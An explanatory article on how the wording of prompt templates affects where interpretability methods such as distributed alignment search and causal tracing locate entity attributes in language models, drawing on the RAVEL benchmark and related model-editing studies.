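# How prompt template choice affects localization and intervention results in entity attribute benchmarks

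## Entity attribute benchmarks and the interventions run on them

An entity attribute benchmark tests methods for finding where a language model represents one attribute of an entity, such as Paris's continent, country, or language. It supplies many entities, the correct value of each attribute for each entity, and prompt templates into which the entities fit. A researcher changes part of the model's internal state, then uses these prompts to check whether the answer about one attribute changes while the answers about the others stay the same.

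*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, introduced a benchmark of this kind. Two broader suites of tests for interpretability methods, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) and *SAEBench* (2025), now include it.

A prompt template is text with a slot for the entity. For example, "{E} is a city in the continent of" becomes a prompt once a city's name fills the slot. The text before the slot is the template's prefix, and the text after it is the suffix. Templates that share a format, such as plain sentences or JSON records, form a template family. Any attribute has many possible templates. A method might find the continent in one place when the prompt is a plain sentence, but elsewhere or not at all when the prompt is a JSON record.

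### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. The model adds both results to the token's existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the top layer, the vector at the prompt's final token determines which token the model predicts next.

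Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. They intervened on the residual stream because everything the attention heads and feed-forward blocks contribute passes through it. They intervened only at the last token of the entity's name, because earlier work had suggested that a model gathers information about an entity there, at the first point where it has processed the whole name. Llama2 splits "Paris" into two tokens, for example, and the last is "is". Using only the last token leaves one candidate site per layer, 32 in all. Huang and colleagues call this restriction a simplification and note that a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers.

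A localization is the claim that a given layer, token, set of neurons or subspace carries an attribute. The entity attribute benchmarks rely on interchange interventions. Other localization methods include causal tracing, which restores single internal states after corrupting the entity, and searching for knowledge neurons in the feed-forward blocks.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

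Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Without an intervention, the model completes the base prompt with "Europe". Suppose also that a researcher believes some part of the residual stream at layer 16 carries the continent. We call that part the feature $F$.

1. The researcher runs the model on the source prompt and records the value of $F$ at the last token of "Tokyo".
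2. The researcher runs the model on the base prompt, stops at layer 16, and overwrites $F$ at the last token of "Paris" with the recorded value. The rest of the vector stays as it was.
3. The remaining layers run as usual. If the model now outputs "Asia", that is evidence that $F$ carries the continent.
4. The researcher repeats the swap, with the same source, layer and feature, on the base prompt "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it comes out as "Japanese", then $F$ carries the language as well.

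Replacing the whole vector could also produce "Asia", because the later layers would then be processing Tokyo. The fourth step is needed to tell the two cases apart. The source prompt is not about continents, and the word "Asia" occurs in neither prompt, so the model must supply it from what it has learned about Tokyo.

In the notation of Huang and colleagues, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $x$ the base prompt, $x'$ the source prompt and $\tau$ the function that reads off the predicted token:

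$$\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x, x') = \tau\big(\mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow \mathrm{GetFeature}(\mathcal{M}(x'),F)}(x)\big)$$

The subscript means "with $F$ fixed to the value it takes when the model runs on $x'$". Taking the value from a real run has a purpose. Most of the numbers one could write into a vector would never arise from any input, and the model's reaction to them would reveal little about its normal working. (The guarantee covers only the feature. A vector that is part Tokyo and part Paris need not be one that any prompt produces.)

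Many researchers call an interchange intervention "activation patching", but Mueller and colleagues point out that activation patching also covers zeroing a component or adding noise to it, whereas an interchange intervention always takes its value from another input. They call the source prompt the "counterfactual input".

### The Cause, Iso and Disentangle scores

One successful swap proves little, so the benchmark counts successes over many pairs of prompts. Let $A$ be the target attribute, $E$ the base entity and $E'$ the source entity, and write $A_E$ for the value of $A$ that belongs to $E$. The Cause score is the share of base prompts about $A$ on which the intervention yields the source entity's value:

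$$\mathrm{Cause}(A,F) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M},F,x,x') = A_{E'}\big]$$

The Iso score, short for isolation, uses base prompts $x^*$ about each of the other attributes $A^*$. It is the share on which the answer remains the base entity's own, first computed for each attribute and then averaged over them:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A,F) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}|}\sum_{A^* \neq A}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M},F,x^*,x') = A^*_E\big]$$

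The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A,F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A,F) + \mathrm{Iso}(A,F)\big]$$

Here is an invented set of outcomes for a feature that is supposed to carry the continent, with only two other attributes in play.

| Base prompt is about | Pairs run | Wanted output | Pairs with the wanted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 10 | the source city's continent | 8 |
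| Country | 10 | the base city's country | 6 |
| Language | 10 | the base city's language | 9 |

Cause is 8/10, or 0.80. Iso is the average of 6/10 and 9/10, which is 0.75. Disentangle is (0.80 + 0.75)/2 = 0.775.

A Disentangle score of 0.5 does not show that an intervention has isolated an attribute. If Paris and Tokyo differ in every attribute, the score is 0.5 both for an intervention that does nothing (Cause 0, Iso 1) and for one that replaces every attribute of Paris with Tokyo's (Cause 1, Iso 0).

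Suppose, in the same invented example, that five of the ten continent pairs used a plain sentence as the base prompt and all five succeeded, while the other five used a JSON record and three succeeded. Cause would be 1.0 for the plain sentence and 0.6 for the JSON record, but the published figure would still be 0.80. The formulas take the expectation over the whole set of prompts, so a score of this kind is always specific to one mix of templates, whether or not anyone states the mix.

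How the prompts are divided among the attributes also matters. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that each base prompt concerns one attribute, so an intervention on any other attribute should leave the output unchanged. Half of the pairs in that paper's test set concern the intervened attribute, so plain accuracy gives equal weight to changing that attribute and leaving the others unchanged, as the Disentangle score does.

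A perfect score may be impossible for any method. Isolating one attribute can require combinations of attributes that do not exist in the world. *SAEBench* gives the example of a model that places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. If a model's later layers derive the language from the country, no feature will pass that test. Huang and colleagues treat such a failure as a finding about how the model organizes its knowledge.

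### What RAVEL contains

RAVEL has five types of entity, and every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. Huang and colleagues built it from existing datasets of facts, increasing the number of entities at least tenfold.

| Entity type | Entities | Templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | continent, country, language, timezone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field, year of the award, gender, year of birth, country of birth |
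| Occupation | 799 | 50 | industry, duty, work location, gender bias |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | pronunciation, definition, third-person singular, past tense |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | color, texture, size, biological category |

In total, there are 6,828 entities, 23 attributes and 420 templates. The city attributes were chosen partly for how they relate to each other. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its timezone makes the country easy to guess but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are largely unrelated, but the answers to both are the same kind of number.

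The attributes also differ greatly in how many answers are possible. Cities have 6 continents and 317 longitudes, while objects have two textures, "soft" and "hard". With two values, any disturbance that changes the model's original answer is likely to produce the source's answer, so a high Cause score for texture is weaker evidence than the same score for longitude.

The prompts come in several formats, and a few real ones show how far apart these are.

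- Plain sentence: "{E} is a city in the continent of".
- Few-shot sentence, which puts a worked example before the slot: "city to country: Toronto is in Canada. {E} is in".
- JSON record: `[{"city": "{E}", "continent": "`, which breaks off where the value should begin.
- Few-shot JSON: `[{"city": "Paris", "country": "France"}, {"city": "{E}", "country": "`.
- Wikipedia sentence: a piece of running text that mentions the entity and calls for no attribute, along the lines of "Tokyo is a large city".

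Some attributes need indirect templates. For a laureate's gender, one template reads "David M. Lee: for his contributions in physics. {E}: for", and the pronoun that follows is the answer. One template for an occupation's gender bias reads "The {E} left early because". This has no correct answer, so Huang and colleagues checked only that the model's choice of pronoun was consistent. One timezone template opens with a false example, which puts Los Angeles in the America/Santiago zone.

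Templates for the same attribute do not always call for the same answer. In *mib ravel*, a public set of city prompts derived from the benchmark, few-shot sentences ending in "is in", which a state could complete, have the label "Missouri" for Joplin and "California" for Arcata. JSON records with a field named "country" have the label "United States" for Farmington and Ketchikan, but "Georgia" for Decatur. The expected continuation also differs in form, starting with a space after a sentence (" Asia") but not after a JSON record's opening quotation mark ("Asia").

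The project's documentation, copied in ecosyste.ms' *RAVEL* (2024), includes one complete evaluation record. The base prompt is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in". The source prompt is a fragment of Wikipedia text, "in what is now southern Vancouver", which the model would naturally continue with "Island". The output should change to "Canada" if the intervention targets the country and stay "Japan" if it targets anything else. A single RAVEL pair can therefore use two templates, a few-shot prompt for the base and loose prose for the source, so anyone asking about "the template" has to specify which one.

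Before intervening, Huang and colleagues filtered the cities and templates for the model under study, because a swap is hard to interpret when the model did not have the right answer to begin with. For Llama2-7B, they kept the 800 cities and 90 city templates on which it was most accurate, with 97.1% accuracy on this set. The intervention scores therefore apply to wordings the model handles well and don't show what happens inside it when a wording leads it to a wrong answer.

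### How the methods pick out a feature

Steps 1 and 2 of the intervention require a feature, which the methods under test must find. Huang and colleagues describe all these methods in one framework. An invertible function called a featurizer rewrites the 4,096-number vector in new coordinates. The method selects some of those coordinates as the feature for the attribute. The intervention copies the selected coordinates from source to base and converts the result back to the original coordinates.

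Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the recorded vectors onto new axes, ordered by how much the vectors vary along each. PCA uses no information about attributes, so Huang and colleagues then train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the new coordinates, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero. They use the coordinates that keep a sizable weight as the feature.

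A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that re-expresses a vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. The SAE for RAVEL had 16,384 entries and was trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type. The same kind of classifier then chose the entries for each attribute, whereas *SAEBench* chooses them with a trained mask. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, so a swap made this way also introduces some error.

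Linear probes are classifiers that predict an attribute from the vector. The variant in RAVEL, the relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP), searches for directions whose removal prevents a classifier from recovering the attribute, and takes the space they span as the feature. RLAP is trained without interventions, so it can select information that is in the vector but that later layers do not use.

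Differential binary masking (DBM) keeps the original coordinates and learns which of them to swap. Each of the 4,096 coordinates gets a switch that can take any value between "base" and "source" but gradually moves toward one end during training. The objective favors switch settings that make the model output the source's value and penalizes setting many switches to "source". Mueller and colleagues use the same abbreviation for "desiderata-based masking" and also apply such masks to PCA and SAE coordinates.

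Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the coordinates themselves. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it as a gradient-based replacement for brute-force search, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. In the form that RAVEL uses, the method learns a matrix $W$ whose $k$ rows are perpendicular directions of unit length, and the intervention computes

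$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{source}}$$

where $h$ is the vector at the last entity token. The part of the base vector that lies along the $k$ directions gives way to the source's, and everything perpendicular to them stays. Training adjusts $W$ until the swap produces the source's attribute value as often as possible. Huang and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 32 to 2,048.

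The training objective of DAS in this form contains only the Cause side, so it does not penalize changes to the other attributes. Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues proposed along with the benchmark, adds a loss for every other attribute whose answer the swap disturbs, and averages those losses so that together they have the same weight as the target's loss. Adding the same losses to DBM gives MDBM. Training explicitly for isolation does not guarantee it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found that the MDAS subspace for language in Llama-3.1-8B did not represent language faithfully in general.

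All these methods learn from text in which the entity appears in a particular context. PCA and the probe use vectors recorded while the model processes the training prompts, DBM and DAS use pairs of those prompts, and the autoencoder uses Wikipedia sentences. A direction that separates Asia from Europe in the recorded vectors might reflect the city alone, or it might depend on something the training templates share.

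For any result on such a benchmark, we can ask whether the location found (the layer, token or subspace) changes with the template, and whether an intervention found with one template has its intended effect on prompts built from another. The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. For example, the continent might be found at layer 16 for both plain sentences and JSON records, but in a different subspace for each format, with neither subspace working for the other format. Or a single subspace might work for both formats, even though a different layer scores best in each.

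## What a change of wording can alter inside the model

Llama2-7B, like GPT-2 and the later Llama models, processes text from left to right, so rewording the text before the entity can change the vector at the last entity token, but rewording the text after the entity cannot.

### The text before the entity and the text after it

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025), a paper on editing the facts stored in a model, gives the standard formula for how each layer updates the residual stream. The starting vector for the token at position $i$ combines an embedding of that token with information about its position. Attention has access only to the token itself and the tokens before it, so with $a$ for the attention output and $m$ for the feed-forward output, layer $l$ computes

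$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)},\dots,h_i^{(l-1)}\big) + m_i^{(l)}$$

The feed-forward output $m_i^{(l)}$ depends only on the vector at position $i$, so no term on the right-hand side comes from a position after $i$. The starting vectors contain no information about later tokens, so neither do the vectors after the first layer, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. The vector at the last entity token therefore depends only on the entity and the prefix, at any layer.

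Here are three RAVEL templates:

- "{E} is a city in the continent of"
- "{E} is a city in the country of"
- "city to country: Toronto is in Canada. {E} is in"

With Paris in the slot, the two prompts that begin with the entity are identical up to the end of the name. The vector at the last token of "Paris" is therefore the same in both at every layer, apart from small rounding differences between runs. The words "continent" and "country" come after the name, so they cannot affect it. In the few-shot prompt, the attention heads at "Paris" can bring in information from "country", "Toronto" and "Canada", so the vector can differ.

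Two prompts give an entity the same vector if the text before it is identical, even if neither prompt begins with the entity. RAVEL's JSON templates for continent, latitude and longitude all open with `[{"city": "` when they have no worked example, so Paris has the same vector in all three, although it may differ from the vector in a plain sentence. The few-shot sentences in *mib ravel* keep the suffix "is in" but change the worked example from "Tokyo is in Japan" to "Rome is in Italy" or another city, so each one can give Paris a different vector.

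A prefix can also matter for reasons unrelated to its meaning. If a model adds position information to the starting vector, moving the entity changes that vector before the first layer. A tokenizer may split a name differently after a quotation mark than after a space. An entity at the start of the input can also show effects specific to first tokens.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) note that when a left-to-right model reaches an entity, it has no access to the question that follows, so training should favor a vector that is useful for any question. A few-shot prefix such as "city to country:" removes much of the uncertainty about the question. The model could then put more information about the country into the vector and less about the language, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

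### The final token, and models that read in both directions

The model predicts its answer from the vector at the prompt's final token, which depends on the whole template. "Paris is a city in the continent of" and "Paris is a city in the country of" both end in "of", but the vectors at "of" can differ greatly because different words precede it. A researcher who looks for the continent at the final token should therefore expect any rewording to matter. At the last entity token, "Paris", the two prompts produce identical vectors because their wording differs only after that token.

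Models such as BERT, which learn by filling in missing words, let each token attend to text on both sides. After one layer, the vector for Paris can already contain information from the word "continent" later in the sentence. A new suffix can change the entity's vector as easily as a new prefix can. An effect of rewording the suffix in BERT therefore doesn't imply that the same change would affect the entity's vector in Llama2.

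A researcher can give a left-to-right model access to the text after an entity mention by repeating the sentence. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, enter each sentence twice, as in "Alice went to Paris. Alice went to Paris", and record the vector at the second mention. By then, the model has processed the whole sentence once, including the words after the first mention.

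### What an interchange intervention copies

These facts about single vectors also constrain interchange interventions, which combine two of them. Rearranging the earlier formula for DAS gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) chooses the tokens and the subspace automatically. Its intervention takes the difference between the source and base vectors, keeps the part that lies in the chosen subspace, and adds that part to the base vector. Anything the two vectors have in common cancels in the subtraction.

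Only text up to the end of the source entity can affect $h_{\text{source}}$. If the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city", cutting it off after "Tokyo" leaves $h_{\text{source}}$ unchanged. The Wikipedia passages that Huang and colleagues use as source prompts therefore affect $h_{\text{source}}$ only through the entity and the words before it.

To see what the difference contains, write $h(E,t)$ for the vector at the last token of entity $E$ after prefix $t$, at some fixed layer. We can split it into three parts:

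$$h(E,t) = e_E + p_t + r_{E,t}$$

The template part $p_t$ is the average vector over all entities after prefix $t$. The entity part $e_E$ is the average vector for $E$ over all prefixes, minus the average over all entities and prefixes. The interaction $r_{E,t}$ is the remainder. This is the same split used in a two-way analysis of variance. It is always possible, so it requires no assumptions about how the model works.

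An interaction arises when a prefix affects some entities differently from others. Durango, the name of cities in Mexico and Colorado, may be an example. In *mib ravel*, Durango is labeled "Mexico" after the worked example "Rio de Janeiro is in Brazil", but "Colorado" after "Rome is in Italy". Some of the dataset's labels look like a model's completions, since Jatai, a Brazilian city, is labeled "Malaysia" after an example about Kuala Lumpur. If the Durango labels are completions too, changing the worked example changed which Durango the model described. The change could occur in the vector for Durango or at a later token, and the output alone is not enough to tell which. A prefix that changes which Durango the vector represents would have no comparable effect on Tokyo.

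For a base entity $E$ after prefix $t$ and a source entity $E'$ after prefix $t'$, the difference is

$$h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}} = (e_{E'} - e_E) + (p_{t'} - p_t) + (r_{E',t'} - r_{E,t})$$

If both prompts have the same prefix, $p_{t'} - p_t$ is zero. Suppose a researcher trains DAS with only one prefix and finds a subspace that works. Adding a direction $u$ that is perpendicular to the subspace and to every difference between entities in the training data changes the intervention by $uu^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$, which is zero for every training pair. The outputs and losses stay the same, including the losses that MDAS adds for the other attributes, so training on one prefix cannot penalize the extra direction. But $u$ may be the direction in which a different prefix shifts every city's vector. If so, the enlarged subspace copies that shift along with the attribute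 when the base and source prompts have different prefixes.

Many such directions can exist. With one prefix, 800 cities give 800 vectors, and the differences between them span at most 799 dimensions. Training therefore provides no information about the effect of a swap in at least 3,297 of Llama2-7B's 4,096 dimensions.

Adding templates solves the problem only if they add new prefixes. Ten templates that all begin with the entity have ten different suffixes but the same empty prefix, so they vary how the model uses the entity's vector but not the vector itself.

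RAVEL's base and source prompts often have different prefixes, so the template part usually does not cancel. In one *mib ravel* pair, the prompts share the prefix "city to country: St. Petersburg is in Russia.", followed by Braga in the base prompt and Osorno in the source prompt. In another, the base prompt begins with a JSON fragment and the source prompt begins with a few-shot sentence about Toronto. Training on pairs with different prefixes can penalize a subspace that carries the template part, but only for the prefix differences in the training data, and only where copying them harms the answer.

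### A two-coordinate illustration

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model's vectors have two coordinates, with Paris at $(1, 0)$ and Tokyo at $(-1, 0)$. The model answers "Europe" when the first coordinate is positive and "Asia" when it is negative. We want it to answer "Asia" for Paris by swapping along a single direction.

One possible direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$, which has length 1. The source minus the base is $(-2, 0)$, and its component along this direction is $-2 \times 0.8 = -1.6$. The intervention adds $-1.6 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (-1.28, -0.96)$ to Paris, which moves it to $(-0.28, -0.96)$. The first coordinate is now negative, so the model outputs "Asia" and the intervention succeeds.

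Suppose the source prompt has a different prefix, which adds 3 to the second coordinate. Tokyo moves to $(-1, 3)$, and the model still answers "Asia". The difference between Tokyo and Paris becomes $(-2, 3)$, with a component of $-1.6 + 1.8 = 0.2$ along the same direction. The intervention then moves Paris to $(1.16, 0.12)$ and fails, because the model still answers "Europe".

| Direction | Source prefix | Where Paris ends up | Answer |
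|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | same as the base | (−0.28, −0.96) | Asia |
| (0.8, 0.6) | adds 3 to the second coordinate | (1.16, 0.12) | Europe |
| (1, 0) | same as the base | (−1, 0) | Asia |
| (1, 0) | adds 3 to the second coordinate | (−1, 0) | Asia |

With a single prefix, both directions have a perfect success rate. A training loss that rewards confident answers would be lower for $(1, 0)$, because that direction leaves the first coordinate at −1 instead of −0.28. Training might therefore find the better direction anyway, but we couldn't tell from the success rate whether it had.

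The same shift can make one swap fail while the reverse swap still works. If Tokyo is the base and Paris, shifted to $(1, 3)$, is the source, swapping along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ moves Tokyo to $(1.72, 2.04)$, and the model answers "Europe", as intended. The Cause score averaged over both swaps would be 0.5 because the feature fails systematically on half the pairs, though the score alone could suggest a weak feature.

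An unfamiliar prefix does no harm here if both prompts have it and it shifts both cities equally. With Paris at $(1, 3)$ and Tokyo at $(-1, 3)$, the shift cancels, Paris ends up at $(-0.28, 2.04)$, and the intervention succeeds. If the prefix instead moved Tokyo to $(-1, 3)$ but left Paris at $(1, 0)$, the prefix and the city would interact, and the intervention would fail even though both prompts had the same prefix.

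A new suffix can make an intervention fail even if both cities' vectors stay the same. Suppose that after some suffix, the later layers use the first coordinate minus half the second. Without an intervention, the model still answers correctly, since Paris gives 1 and Tokyo gives −1. But after the swap along $(0.8, 0.6)$, Paris is at $(-0.28, -0.96)$, which gives $-0.28 + 0.48 = 0.20$, so the model still answers "Europe". Swapping along $(1, 0)$ gives −1 and still works. Testing several suffixes can therefore expose a poor direction.

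### How far a prefix moves an entity in practice

How much this matters in a real model depends on how large the shift is and whether later layers use the directions in which it occurs. The published measurements are indirect.

Gurnee and Tegmark recorded the residual stream at the last token of place names, people and titles in Llama-2 models, and used linear probes to predict facts such as latitude and longitude, or a date. The names appeared alone, after a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of", or after ten random tokens. In the 70-billion-parameter model, asking for the fact made little or no difference to the probes' accuracy. The random tokens reduced it more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected.

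The design may explain part of that gap. The question gave every place the same prefix, and a shift that is the same for every place does not make the places harder to tell apart. The random tokens differed for each name, so any shift they caused varied from name to name and acted as noise. The coordinates remain readable after a sensible prefix, but this result does not show how far the vector moved or whether an intervention trained without the prefix would still work.

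In *See the Unseen*, Huang, Lei and colleagues (2024) compared activations more directly, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For 20,877 facts from a model-editing benchmark, they recorded the activations inside a feed-forward block at the last token of the subject's name, then subtracted the activations for one wording from those for a paraphrase. For example, one prompt opens with "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux", while its paraphrase puts an unrelated sentence before her name. The differences were mostly close to zero and spread evenly on both sides. For comparison, they also inserted an opening parenthesis before each subject and measured the differences at that token. These were more lopsided in GPT2-XL, with a skewness of −5.12 against −0.53 for the subject. In GPT-J, the gap was much smaller (0.45 against −0.20).

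Huang, Lei and colleagues conclude that context causes only small shifts at the subject. This may not apply to RAVEL, because they measured feed-forward activations, whereas DAS usually works on the residual stream. They also pooled all the coordinates into one histogram, which cannot show whether many small changes add up along some direction. A shift of only 0.05 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a total length of 3.2. The paraphrases shared few words with the originals, but some of the differing words came after the subject, where they could not have affected its activations.

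Context has more to change when a name is ambiguous, because it determines which entity the name refers to. Sakata and colleagues tested whether mentions of the same entity form a cluster, separate from mentions of other entities. In Llama-2-7B's embeddings, before any layer has used the context, mentions of the country Georgia and the US state Georgia are mixed together. By layer 8 they are clearly separated, and the summary score for ambiguous names rises from 0.38 to 0.87. Context therefore changes the vector of an ambiguous name substantially, yet mentions of the same entity still cluster across many contexts. Each sentence appeared twice in the input, so some of the useful context came from words that follow the name in the sentence.

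Huang and colleagues also found that the attributes of known entities remain readable in new templates. At layer 7 of Llama2-7B, linear probes had an accuracy of 1.00 for all six city attributes on familiar cities in new templates. This is weaker evidence of a stable representation than it seems, because a probe can give a familiar city's country by identifying the city, without finding a general direction for countries. Also, when a new template has a prefix used in training, the probe receives a vector it was already trained on.

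Research on model editing shows that prefixes can also affect a model's behavior. MEMIT, a method that changes feed-forward weights to replace one fact with another, runs the prompt after several different openings and averages the activations at the last subject token. This reduces the influence of any single opening, but only for the kinds of openings included in the average. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested MEMIT's edits with more distracting sentences placed before the prompt. The edits succeeded 90.9% of the time with no added sentence, 88.0% when the sentence contained a common word connected with the original answer, and 72.7% when the connected word was rare.

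Such a drop doesn't show that the subject's vector moved far. In one case, an edit replaced Apple with Amazon as Tim Cook's employer, but when a question about the iPhone came before the prompt, the model went back to "Apple", and "iPhone" received the most attention. Later tokens can attend directly to the prefix, so it can change the answer without acting through the vector for "Cook".

### Which changes test the vector and which test its use

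A new base prefix can therefore change both the entity's vector and how the model computes the answer at later tokens. The effect of a new source prefix is easier to interpret, because the intervention copies only the feature at the entity from the source run. The possibilities below are for an intervention at the last entity token of a left-to-right model.

| Part of the pair that changes | What it can alter | What the comparison tests |
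|---|---|---|
| Source suffix | nothing in the result | whether the code records the right token |
| Source prefix | the value copied into the base run | the stored vector |
| Base suffix | how later tokens use the vector | use only |
| Base prefix | the base vector and the context available to later tokens | both together |

Swapping vectors between two prompts about the same entity can further isolate the effect of a prefix. The researcher runs "Paris is a city in the continent of" and replaces the whole vector at the last token of "Paris" with the one from "city to country: Toronto is in Canada. Paris is in". The two vectors have the same entity part, so they differ only in the template part and the interaction. If the answer is no longer "Europe", the prefix has changed something the later layers depend on. If it is still "Europe", the shift was harmless on that prompt, though it could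 still disrupt a swap between Paris and Tokyo in a tilted subspace.

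## Layers and circuits found with different wordings

Rewording a prompt can change an entity's vector or how the model uses it. A localization method combines both effects in one result, such as a layer number or a list of components. When two wordings give different results, some of the difference may come from the wording and some from the method.

### Causal tracing, step by step

Causal tracing starts with a prompt that the model completes correctly. The researcher corrupts the entity so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then tests which internal states can restore it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

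1. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and records the state at every token and layer. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle" and runs the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher repeats the noised run, but overwrites the state at one token and one layer with the value from step 1. The remaining layers run as usual.
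4. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, the restored state carries information that helps the model reach the answer. Repeating step 3 for every token and layer gives a grid of effects.

With $o$ for the correct answer and $v_{i,l}$ for the recorded state at token $i$ and layer $l$, each entry in the grid is

$$\mathrm{Effect}(i,l) = p(o \mid \text{noised prompt},\ v_{i,l}\ \text{restored}) - p(o \mid \text{noised prompt})$$

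Hase and colleagues divide this by the total drop in probability, here 0.922, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If restoring some state raised the probability to 0.4, for example, its effect would be 0.399/0.922, or about 0.43. For each layer, they take the largest effect over all tokens. A researcher who wants a single location can then choose the layer with the highest value.

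In practice, researchers restore several neighboring layers together. Hase and colleagues use a window of five layers by default and ten in the Space Needle example, so a result reported for one layer reflects a range of layers. With a ten-layer window, a trace that peaks at layer 16 and one that peaks at layer 20 share six restored layers.

Unlike an interchange intervention, causal tracing takes the state it restores from an undamaged run of the same prompt. Restoring that state may bring back everything the model knows about the Space Needle, so a large effect does not show that the state encodes the city separately from the other attributes, and causal tracing has no equivalent of the Iso score to test this.

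A prompt's wording can affect the result even if the model stores the fact in the same place. The noise is applied only to the entity, so the rest of the prompt still provides clues, and some wordings make the right answer easier to guess than others. The layer with the largest effect can also change easily when several layers have nearly the same effect.

### Two landmarks, six wordings

In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) present a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, and use it to check whether causal tracing identifies the same layer when a prompt is reworded. They tested GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and kept only prompts that the model completed with the expected city.

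| Prompt | Expected answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

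These are a few hand-picked cases. Benz and colleagues say that other facts and rewordings showed similar patterns, but give no numbers. They also don't report how much the traced layer varies when the wording stays the same and only the random noise changes. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a difference of four layers is large.

The Eiffel Tower prompt that traced to layer 20 also differs in meaning from the other two. They are about where the tower stands, while this one is about where it is the most iconic structure, and "France" or "the world" would complete it just as well. Without this prompt, the Eiffel Tower results range from layer 12 to layer 16, the same four-layer spread as for the Space Needle.

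Two of the prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the vector at the last token of "Tower" is the same in both undamaged runs. If the traced state is at that token, step 3 restores the same value both times, and the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how later tokens use the restored state or from noise in the method, not from a difference in how GPT2-XL represents the tower. If the traced state is at a later token, such as the final "of" or "in", its value can differ between the prompts. Benz and colleagues give the layer for each prompt but not the token, so either case is possible. If the tool takes the largest effect over all tokens, as Hase and colleagues do, the token could even differ between the prompts.

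For both landmarks, the prompt beginning "You can find the" traced four layers earlier than the prompt beginning with "The" and the landmark's name. The new prefix may be the cause, but the suffix also changed, from "is in the middle of" to "in the city of" for one landmark and from "is located in downtown" to "in downtown" for the other. Two facts are also too few to rule out coincidence.

The Space Needle prompts also show that a model can favor the right city partly because of a word in the template's suffix. Benz and colleagues ranked the possible next tokens at each layer by applying the model's final output matrix to the residual stream. In the two prompts that end in "downtown", "Seattle" was among the top ten tokens by layer 3 or earlier, long before the traced layers of 18 and 14. It did not appear that early when "downtown" came at the start of the sentence. Benz and colleagues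 attribute the early appearance to a direct association between "downtown" and "Seattle".

Benz and colleagues conclude that causal tracing may be unsuitable for locating a fact in a single layer, although the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model. Their examples support that conclusion, but much less so the idea that GPT2-XL stores a fact in different places depending on the wording.

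### Traced layers and successful edits

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that model edits do not necessarily work best at the layer where causal tracing locates the information, so a shift in the traced layer may not change which layer is best to edit. They used ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a new answer about an entity. ROME was introduced together with causal tracing, and the layers it edits were chosen partly from tracing results averaged over many facts.

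Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then edited each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If an edit raised the new answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.90, the score would be 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was slightly negative (−0.13). At most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits still worked at layers 4–9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make them.

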